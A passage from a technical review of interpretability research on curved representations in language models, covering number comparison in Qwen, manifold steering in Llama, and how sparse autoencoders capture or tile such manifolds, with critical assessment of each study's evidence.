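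The swap worked in 94% of new cases, although the activation has 3,584 dimensions. For example, copying the component for 99 from a prompt with 99 and 61 into a prompt with 12 and 61 made Qwen answer 12 rather than 99. The swap therefore changed which position won, and Qwen took the value itself from elsewhere.

A head in layer 14 copies the first number, y₁, to the token of the second, y₂. The activation there then contains

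v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and f₁ and f₂ increase with the number. A straight line in this plane separates the cases where y₁ is larger from those where y₂ is, as in the last step of Haiku's line-breaking. When the researchers set both coordinates to the values for chosen numbers, Qwen's answers changed predictably.

The model applies a nonlinear calculation to this linear representation. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, such as when both are small, while others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that works for all values. The researchers identified 12 important neurons across the two layers. Changing the activation in the plane had much less effect when they held these neurons at their original values.

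With three numbers, Qwen also uses one direction to store whether each number is the largest so far, and a later head combines this information. Intervening on the individual number directions shifted Qwen's scores but often didn't change its answer, so the evidence is weaker than for two numbers.

Searching thousands of dimensions for a direction that changes the output can produce false positives. When Hindupur and colleagues used only 16 training examples, they found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69% of new cases, so they used 128 examples instead. They also note that their interventions show one direction is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Without it, Qwen might still compare the numbers another way.

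The interventions also used only numbers that were more than ten apart and had different first digits. Qwen compares 57 and 58 correctly too, but the swaps didn't test whether the same direction is precise enough for such comparisons, where circles would be most useful.

### Separating order from identity

*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* studies how a representation can be used both to find the largest number and to identify which number it is. It uses a tiny attention model instead of a language model. The model reads 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, has to output the largest so far. It has a single attention layer without the usual matrices, so attention depends directly on the dot products of the number vectors. It was right more than 99.9% of the time.

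Let E_q be the vector of the current number q and E_m the vector of a larger number m that came earlier. To select m, the current token must give m a higher score than it gives itself:

E_q · E_m > E_q · E_q

This requires E_m to be longer than E_q, so the vectors must get longer as the numbers increase. The arrangement with the smallest total squared length for a given margin is a ray, E_i = a_i p, where p is a fixed direction and a_i increases with i. But on a ray, the model can't output the number it has selected. If U_j is the output vector for the answer j, its score is a_i(p · U_j). The factor a_i multiplies every score equally, so the same answer gets the highest score whichever number is selected.

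The model therefore needs something besides order, but it doesn't need a curve. An offset line with E_i = (a_i, 1) and U_j = (2a_j, −a_j²) gives the score

2a_i a_j − a_j² = a_i² − (a_i − a_j)²

which is highest when j = i.

The trained model nevertheless learned a curve. The first principal component holds 70% of the variance and puts the numbers almost perfectly in order, while the curve bends in the remaining components. Suppose the input is 1, 40, 25, 55, 80, for which the correct output is 1, 40, 40, 55, 80. Replacing only the order component of 40 with that of 70 should make the token rank above 55 but still be output as 40, giving 1, 40, 40, 40, 80. Replacing everything except the order component should make the token rank below 55 but be output as 70 until 55 appears, giving 1, 70, 70, 55, 80.

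At 40% of the relevant positions in experiments of this kind, swapping the order component changed how long the token stayed the maximum. It changed the token's identity at fewer than 1%. Swapping the rest changed the identity at 92% and the order at fewer than 3%. The order swap failed most often when the competing numbers were close, because the model then spread its attention over several tokens. Swaps along the second principal component or random directions had no effect, but they moved the vectors much less, so this control is weak.

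A probe for the number's value would have been misleading, because it reached an R² of 0.98 along a direction that had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the order direction. A variant whose output stage could have read numbers from a ray learned a similar curve, so the need to name the number doesn't explain the curve. In another variant, attention depended on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, and the order direction disappeared. How a layer reads vectors can therefore determine which parts of a shape are useful.

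### Which calculations need the curve

The case for circles is strongest for addition. The last digit of a sum repeats every ten numbers, which a circle represents directly, and the experiment with GPT-J shows that small errors along a line quickly spoil the result. Detecting a small gap between a character count and a line width also seems to benefit from a curve, because it requires the same precision over a range of 150 values. Deciding which of two well-separated numbers is larger needs only one direction for each number, and so does checking whether a word fits once the remaining range is short. Naming a number needs at least one more dimension, but may not need a curve.

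Numbers appear on both sides of this division, so whether a model uses the curve depends less on the concept than on the operation and the precision it requires. Even a comparison may need more than one direction when the values are close. When the running-maximum model was given just two neighbouring numbers, with the larger one first, it was right only 56% of the time. Its order direction often ranked numbers this close the wrong way round.

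## Steering along a manifold instead of a straight line

The shape of a curve also matters when changing a model's answer gradually. Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, and a straight line between two points on a curve passes through activations that the model may never produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) tests whether moving along the curve gives more natural outputs.

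### What lies between two days

If the seven days lie on an ideal circle of radius one, Monday is at 0° and Thursday is at 154°. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation points in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only cos 77°, or 0.22, from the centre, while natural activations are all at a distance of one. If a later layer scores each day with a dot product, Tuesday and Wednesday each get 0.20 there, compared with 0.90 at the same angle on the circle. A token unrelated to days could then outscore both.

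If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, but each is the nearest day for only 14% of the line's length. Real curves bend through more dimensions, so a straight line between two values can also pass close to a third value that doesn't belong between them.

Steering in a straight line can move activations off the manifold even when a linear probe works well. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix with points (t, cos t, sin t). A probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate. But adding π to that coordinate at t = 0 gives (π, 1, 0), which is two units away from the natural activation for π, (π, −1, 0). The right steering direction depends on the current value of t.

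### Matching curves in activations and outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers, and used PCA to reduce each activation to 64 numbers. They then averaged the activations by correct answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. Finally, they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. The curve is a loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages. (Feucht and colleagues found no circle for the answer where the same model forms the sum, so the loop may appear only in later layers.)

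They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. They measured how far apart two such lists are with the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2:

H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2 = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Suppose the model always gives 80% to the right day and 10% to each of its neighbours. The outputs for Wednesday and Thursday are then 0.66 apart, and those for Wednesday and Friday are 0.95 apart. Wednesday and Saturday are at the maximum distance of 1, because their outputs don't overlap. If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be 1 apart and the outputs would not form a circle. The circle therefore comes from the small probabilities the model gives to wrong answers.

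The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have approximately the same geometry, apart from scale. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Length along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring values, so lengths along any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with fairly even steps, will be highly correlated. If the 90 steps between ages varied independently by up to a factor of two on each curve, the correlation would still be above 0.99. Some correspondence is also likely because the activations are taken close to the output, where similar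 activations lead to similar probabilities.

### Following the curve

The steering experiments are more informative because they change the activations. For each pair of values, the researchers moved from one average, h₀, to the other, h₁, in 50 steps, with t rising from 0 to 1:

straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are coordinates on the curve, such as an angle for weekdays or a position in the alphabet for letters, and s converts a coordinate into an activation. At each step, they inserted the activation into 16 prompts, ran the rest of Llama's computation and averaged the outputs.

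Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* adds that steering along the line can make Llama predict tokens that aren't days, as expected if the days' scores shrink near the centre. Sarfati and colleagues had seen a similar contrast when they steered an inferred mean.

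Wurgaft and colleagues measured the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), from each output to the nearest point on the output curve, and summed these distances over the 50 steps.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

On average, outputs were 2.8 times closer to natural ones when steering followed the curve.

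The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. On the straight line, the researchers replaced all of it, while along the curve they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could favour the curve, but it can't explain the results for weekdays and letters, which had only 49 and 48 prompts. The activations of 49 prompts differ along at most 48 directions, so 64 components capture every difference between them, and the rest is the same for all prompts. The improvement on these two tasks is about as large as on the others.

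A more serious problem is that the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line uses only the two endpoints. Short straight segments joining each average to the next would use the same information as the curve without assuming that the path is smooth. This path might do nearly as well, because the midpoint of each segment on the ideal circle is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not test it. Their result shows that the intermediate values lie away from the straight line and that this affects the output, but not that a smooth curve connects them. It is still stronger evidence about shape than the noise test by Tiblias and colleagues.

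The measure of naturalness also can't detect harm to the rest of the answer or to the model's other abilities, because the output curve comes from the same task. Since the measure uses the nearest point on the curve, an intervention that left the output at Monday throughout would score very well. The measure is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the answer has changed as intended.

### From outputs back to activations

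Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced outputs along the output curve and searched for a path through activation space that would produce them. They started with the straight line and adjusted ten control points of a smooth path until the outputs were as close as possible to the targets. They then compared this path with the activation curve, using an R² that would be 1 if the path lay exactly on the curve. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with between 0.23 and 0.42 for the straight line.

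The researchers limited the search to the first 32 of the 64 principal components, where natural activations vary most. In the full space of 4,096 dimensions, a search would have far more ways to produce the same outputs. A weekday output has only seven independent probabilities, so even with 32 dimensions there are about 25 directions in which a small step leaves the output unchanged. The R² also doesn't measure departures from the curve in directions along which the curve hardly varies.

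For months, letters and ages, they also penalised paths whose activations had unusual lengths, to stop the search from taking shortcuts through very long activations. Unnatural activations can therefore produce natural outputs, so the reverse test supports only the weaker claim that, among activations similar to the usual ones, those that produce intermediate answers tend to follow the curve. The low score for ages may come partly from the search, since ten control points can't reproduce every bend in a curve through dozens of ages.

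### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the straight line, the curve and the path from the reverse search as shortest paths under three different geometries. A geometry assigns a matrix G to every activation h, and a small step δ from h has the squared length δᵀG(h)δ. The three choices are:

- flat: G = I, which gives ordinary distance and straight lines
- density-based: G = I / (αp(h) + β), where p(h) is how common activations like h are, and α and β are positive constants
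- output-based: G = JᵀgJ + εI, where J describes how the output changes with the activation, g measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small positive number

Under the density-based geometry, a step is short where natural activations are common and long elsewhere. In ordinary distance, the arc from Monday to Thursday on the ideal circle is 2.69 long and the straight line is 1.95. The arc therefore becomes the shorter path once a step inside the circle counts as about 1.4 times as long as an equal step along it. Under the output-based geometry, the length of a step is the size of the change it causes in the output, and ε adds a small length for steps that change nothing.

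The paper argues that the density-based and output-based geometries give nearly the same paths because both reflect the structure of the concept. But the researchers did not compute shortest paths from either formula. They used the spline in place of the density-based path and the reverse search in place of the output-based one, so the evidence for agreement is the R² of 0.47 to 0.78. The two geometries can't agree throughout the full activation space, because two activations with the same output are almost no distance apart under the output-based geometry, even if one of them never occurs naturally.

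### A grid learned from the prompt

Training text reflects the order of weekdays and ages. To test a structure that Llama could not have learned in training, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each a neighbour on the grid of the word before it. Park and others had already shown that models learn such a grid from the prompt and rearrange their activations to match it.

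The researchers fitted a smooth surface through the 25 averages, using each word's row and column as its coordinates. The surface was dome-shaped, which they attribute to the walk visiting the inner cells more often. Distances along it correlated at 0.99 with distances along the matching output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. When they changed only one coordinate, probability moved through adjacent cells in order and mostly stayed in the same row or column. Steering along straight lines again produced jumps. A 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder gave similar results.

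A second coordinate can also represent uncertainty. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed a circle, and together the circles formed a bent cylinder. Steering around each of the first three circles kept the days in order, and the model was less certain on each circle than on the one before.

They also steered a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. In its activations, the car's positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump. Goodfire attributes such jumps to straight lines that happen to cross the activation for another position. The images are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 between activations and outputs, which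 means little here because the researchers calculated the "output" from the distance between each activation and the average for each position.

### A second test of the same tasks

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran the four addition tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with questions in many different wordings. They confined both the straight line and the spline to the 64 principal components, and the spline's advantage almost vanished. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs:

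| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned from outputs | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

Neither path steered the model reliably, so this result does not cleanly refute the original finding. On weekdays, the most likely token was a day at only 4–5% of the steps, and the target day was the most likely token at the end for 29% of pairs. With varied wording, the 64 components may have held too little of the information that determines the answer. Still, the result suggests that the original improvement could depend on prompts that all follow one template.

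The third row is Oozeer and colleagues' own method. They trained a network to encode activations so that the distance between two codes matched the Hellinger distance between the outputs, then searched for the shortest path under that distance. It needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. It gave the target more probability than the other methods on every task (for ages, 79% compared with 14%). But it passed through only 14% of the ages in between, while the spline passed through 95%.

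The learned path also replaced the whole activation. In 22 tests on weekdays and months, versions limited to the 64 components did not steer the model at all, so the improvement may come from replacing more of the activation rather than from the learned geometry. A straight line between whole activations would be the right control. For weekdays, the researchers computed the output-based geometry exactly, and the resulting path differed from the learned one by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the network learned the right geometry. But both searches started from the straight line, so the paths may agree because neither moved far from it.

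### Beyond ordered answers

Fitting a spline requires labelled values in a known order, and in both studies the model answers with the value itself, as a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the same approach would work for refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which appear over a whole answer. Other methods don't need ordered labels.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate an output-based geometry directly from the model's weights and current activation. If q is the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest, a small step δ changes the score by qᵀδ and disturbs the model's predictions by about ½δᵀGδ. The step that changes the score by ρ with the least disturbance is

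δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

In practice, G needs a small correction to be invertible. Suppose q = (1, 1) and a step along the first axis disturbs the predictions four times as much as an equal step along the second. The step (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1 and causes a disturbance of 0.625. The best step, (0.2, 0.8), raises the score by the same amount but causes a disturbance of only 0.4. The method recalculates the direction as the activation moves, so the path can bend without a fitted curve.

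The researchers tested the method on verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs". In the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the median disturbance to unrelated predictions was 1.8 to 3.6 times smaller than with five existing methods, for the same change in the verb. A flat-geometry version of the method caused 1.8 times as much disturbance as the full method in Llama and 2.5 times as much in Qwen, so the geometry itself helps. Reduced disturbance is better evidence of practical value than closeness to a fitted curve, because it measures effects outside the concept. But the test covers only a single next token, and each existing method caused less disturbance than the new one in 12–31% of cases.

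*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) steers behavioural traits using only examples with and without each trait. It applies PCA to products of an activation's coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. A straight path in that larger space becomes a curved path through the activations. In Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, this worked better than straight-line steering for traits such as power-seeking, and it improved steering for many emotional traits in open-ended answers.

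Their explanation, that the activations are curved, has weaker support. They compress activations into short codes, then divide the length of the shortest path between two codes by the straight-line distance between them. They treat any ratio other than 1 as evidence against flat geometry. But the path length is in the units of the activations and the straight-line distance is in the units of the codes, so flat data can also give a ratio other than 1. For example, if decoding multiplied every distance by ten, flat data would have a ratio of 10.

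Prompts can outperform steering methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on open-ended instructions in two Gemma 2 models. In the 2B model, adding the difference between two average activations raised the expression of a concept by 0.31 points on a two-point scale and lowered fluency by 0.26. A written prompt raised expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. No activation method in either model expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt without causing more side effects overall.

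One of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues tested rotates activations towards a concept without changing their length. In the 2B model, it improved the combined score for expression, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1 out of 2, so leaving the straight line is not enough by itself to improve steering much. They did not test spline steering. Their 500 concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and few such concepts have ordered values that a curve could be fitted through.

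## What sparse autoencoders do to a manifold

Every atom in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, so the atoms look like separate concepts even when several belong to one curve. A dictionary can rebuild the points of a curve in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a few atoms span the flat space that contains the curve, so the same atoms fire for every point and their strengths act as coordinates. In tiling, many atoms each cover one stretch of the curve and fire only there. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the stretches barely overlap, so the atoms rarely fire together. In dilution, several partly redundant atoms fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

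A low reconstruction error doesn't show which of these an autoencoder is doing, but the difference matters to anyone who interprets atoms one at a time. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One atom is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another has a label about extreme heat. They fire at opposite ends of a single temperature curve, which neither label mentions.

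### Why an autoencoder might tile

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Adding atoms kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens.

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose the atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, and the two nearest atoms rebuild each point exactly. If neighbouring atoms are an angle φ apart (in radians), their strengths add up to 2 tan(φ/2)/φ on average. This average is 1.27 with four atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. A penalty on the sum of the strengths therefore favours more atoms, but the benefit of adding them shrinks quickly.

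How many atoms can be added before the loss stops falling depends on the manifold's shape. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to 10,000 atoms. But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as they do if a feature varies in intensity, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a plane. Michaud and colleagues think the autoencoder uses one atom for each end of each axis because an atom's strength can't be negative.

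An autoencoder could use so many atoms to tile one common manifold that it has fewer left to represent rarer features. In a simulation with one such manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. This happens if the loss on the manifold falls as n^(−β) with the number of atoms n, the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and β is smaller than α.

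Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real autoencoders meet this condition. From the firing rates of atoms in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, they estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, since the rates fall as i^(−0.57) to i^(−0.74), which makes α negative under their formula. With a negative α, tiling would not crowd out rarer features, provided that atoms fire about as often as the features they represent.

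### When a few atoms are enough

In the formal definition, an autoencoder captures a manifold M with precision ε if there is one fixed set S of atoms, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension k, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over i in S, for every x on M

Here Dᵢ is an atom and zᵢ(x) is its strength. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. First, k atoms in the dictionary span the manifold's subspace. Second, the largest overlap between any two atoms, μ = max |Dᵢ · Dⱼ|, satisfies

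μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Third, the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most some small λ. An idealised encoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The idealised encoder picks the atom with the largest dot product in absolute value, subtracts its contribution and repeats. The overlap condition ensures that it never picks a wrong atom. For a circle, k = 2. Let x = aD₁ + bD₂, with |a| at least as large as |b|. The dot product of x with D₁ is then at least |a|(1 − μ) in absolute value, while its dot product with any atom outside the pair is at most 2μ|a|. The encoder is therefore sure to pick an atom from the pair if 1 − μ > 2μ, which means the overlap μ must be below 1/3. For a curve that needs six dimensions, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, the overlap must be below 1/11.

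The theorem assumes that the right atoms already exist, so it doesn't predict whether training will produce them. It also doesn't cover dictionaries that tile. When eight atoms are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71, far above one third.

A more basic problem is that the idealised encoder can use negative strengths, while the autoencoders in the paper can't. With non-negative strengths, two atoms reach only the wedge between them. Under the one-third condition, that wedge is at most 109.5° wide, or 30% of a circle centred on the origin. Covering the whole circle with atoms in its plane takes at least three, and some pair of them must be at least 120° apart. Their cosine similarity is then −0.5 or lower, which breaks the one-third condition. The theorem therefore can't show that a real autoencoder captures such a circle.

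A sparse autoencoder can still capture a loop that lies away from the origin. In the autoencoder plots by Engels and colleagues, the loop of days of the week surrounded a direction that tracked intensity. Three orthogonal atoms with non-negative strengths can reach every point of such a loop if its distance from the origin along that direction is at least 1.41 times its radius.

### Three regimes in synthetic data

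To see all three regimes, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 512 atoms that kept only the K largest strengths for each input, with K between 3 and 25.

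The capture score measures how well a few atoms chosen for each manifold can rebuild its contribution on their own. The score peaked when about four atoms were active (K = 4). With fewer active atoms, the autoencoder shattered the manifolds, and single atoms represented several unrelated ones. With more, many redundant atoms fired at each point, an effect called dilution.

The peak at K = 4 is puzzling. The eight types have embedding dimensions between one and four, with an average of 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once takes 10 or 11 active atoms, but K = 4 allows only one per manifold. The peak may therefore mark the best compromise available rather than capture in the strict sense. The test is also easier than a language model in one respect, because the 48 subspaces need 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, and so the data do not meet the paper's own condition for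 superposition.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

The same researchers then trained 25 autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. The researchers analysed only the 16 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested these on nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperature, places and the formality of a sentence.

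Reconstruction, averaged over concepts and designs, kept improving as the researchers allowed more atoms, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

This test may overstate the dilution. A circle centred on the origin needs at least three non-negative atoms, which is more than its embedding dimension. The activations also vary in ways unrelated to the concept. The 420 prompts about days vary the time as well, and the sentence-length data are 5,000 Wikipedia sentences on many subjects. If the score includes that variation, atoms for other properties will delay the levelling-off. Nobody knows each manifold's exact contribution to Llama's activations, as the researchers did for the synthetic data.

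Plots of when individual atoms fire are more direct evidence. On the curve of years, the strongest atoms rose and fell smoothly and overlapped with one another, like hippocampal neurons that respond to overlapping patches of a room. In the plots for days, different atoms dominated around different days. But most autoencoders also learned atoms for the decade and atoms for a particular last digit, which fired every ten years. An atom for years ending in 7 covers many separate stretches of the curve, so tiling describes it only loosely.

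### Grouping atoms by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers have to work out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues clustered atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that the atoms that capture a manifold may be nearly orthogonal, and that atoms that tile distant stretches of it may point in different directions. They group atoms by when they fire, using the Ising model, a physics model of magnets.

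Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between atoms i and j, given the state of all the others. With J = 0.5, the odds that one atom is active are e^(4J) = e², or 7.4, times as high when the other is active. With J = −0.5, they are 7.4 times lower. Plain correlation would also link two atoms that fire together only because each of them tends to fire with a third.

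Capture should produce positive links, because the atoms fire together, and shattering should produce negative ones, because the atoms exclude each other. The method therefore looks for groups of atoms with strong links of either sign, then keeps the groups whose strengths vary mainly along a few principal components.

The researchers compared the Ising links with other measures of similarity on nine atoms, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one atom fires given that another does, separated the concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. But nine atoms are a very small sample, and the way they were selected may have put similarity of direction at a disadvantage. If the researchers chose atoms as they did in the capture test, each new atom had to explain what the earlier ones had missed, which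 favours atoms that point in different directions. The comparison also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

On one of the Llama autoencoders, the full method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this manifold as a hypothesis and did not test whether Llama uses it.

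They call the method "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of links. Under dilution, which they found in Llama, a group contains both positive and negative links and has no clear boundary. Goodfire likewise doubts that processing atoms after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing new dictionary designs.

### Wider dictionaries and the geometry of a layer

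Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, applied a similar idea to the whole activation cloud. They asked why wider dictionaries help more at some layers than at others, and used all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual stream, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models (26 in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B model). For a fixed number of active atoms, they describe the reconstruction error of a dictionary with n atoms as

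L(n) = An^(−α) + B

where α is the rate of improvement and B is a floor that extra atoms can't remove. Most layers have autoencoders of only two common widths, too few to estimate a floor, so the main analysis sets B to zero. With α = 0.23, a dictionary four times as wide has 27% less error. With α = 0.12, it has only 15% less.

The researchers estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and its curvature from how far neighbourhoods depart from a flat space as they grow. The rate was lower where dimension and curvature were higher. The table shows how much of the variation in α between layers each predictor explains, first on all layers and then on blocks of layers left out of the fit. (A negative score is worse than always guessing the average.)

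| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, left-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, left-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry predicts α well, and a formula fitted to one model also worked on the other. But the comparison with depth is less decisive than it looks, because the depth curves have to extrapolate to layers they weren't fitted to, which such curves do badly, while the geometric predictors use measurements from those layers. Geometry also could not predict the variation in α that remained after the spline accounted for depth. Another property that changes smoothly through the network might therefore predict α equally well.

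The curvature measure may also respond to more than bending. It compares how much of the variance among a point's 30 nearest neighbours, and among its 200 nearest, falls outside a fixed number of directions, chosen to match the layer's estimated dimension. Thirty neighbours can vary along at most 30 directions, so the 20 directions with the most variance always hold at least two thirds of it. With 200 neighbours, the guaranteed share is a tenth. A flat cloud with more dimensions than TwoNN detects would therefore seem curved.

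A synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the geometry themselves. They made 150 manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and different amounts of bending, and trained autoencoders with 32 active atoms on each. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained with the widest dictionary, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders rebuilt flat manifolds almost perfectly.

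The reason is that a few atoms span a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it. A surface with d dimensions can bend into as many as d(d + 1)/2 further directions. Including its own dimensions, a six-dimensional surface can therefore occupy up to 27 directions, which 32 atoms can cover, but a seven-dimensional surface can occupy up to 35, which is too many for them.

Some Gemma layers show the same pattern. Three layers of the 2B model have autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a floor. Across these layers, α fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose when the fit had no floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when it had one. Higher curvature at these layers therefore goes with a higher floor, not with a slower approach to it. Zaher and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since only six layers across the two models allow such a fit. The autoencoders in the collection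 were also trained unequally, and the widest received about a quarter of the tokens they probably needed.

These results don't show that Gemma's individual concepts are curved. The measurements cover each layer's whole cloud of activations, in which many features overlap, whereas each synthetic dataset contained a single manifold.

### Unstable dictionaries

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different atoms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of the atoms recur from one run to the next. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain this, because many sets of atoms can span or tile the same shape equally well.

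The evidence compares autoencoders of different designs. Their atoms matched poorly, but the patterns of strengths for points on a known manifold matched well. This fits the explanation but is a weak test of it, because autoencoders that all rebuild the same points accurately must preserve much of the same arrangement, whatever causes their atoms to differ.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested instability directly by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different random starts. They counted an atom as recurring if another run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of atoms recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable atoms differed from run to run but together occupied much the same subspace. In a synthetic test with 20 features confined to a plane, atoms for those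 features recurred only about a quarter of the time, while atoms for features outside the plane almost always recurred.

The results support the idea that a dictionary can end up with different atoms for the same region, but they are weaker evidence that concept manifolds are the cause. The shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, far larger than the subspace of any circle or curve in this literature. The unstable atoms mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable atoms.

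The share of unstable atoms also depends on the autoencoder's design. On the same activations, the standard design with a penalty on total strength had only 0.3% unstable atoms at a similar sparsity, though it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Instability was also much more common in an untrained GPT-2, which cannot have learned curves for days or years. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not account for every unstable atom. A more specific test would compare how often atoms recur for days, colours and years with how often they recur for equally frequent concepts that are simply present or absent.

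### Steering with single atoms

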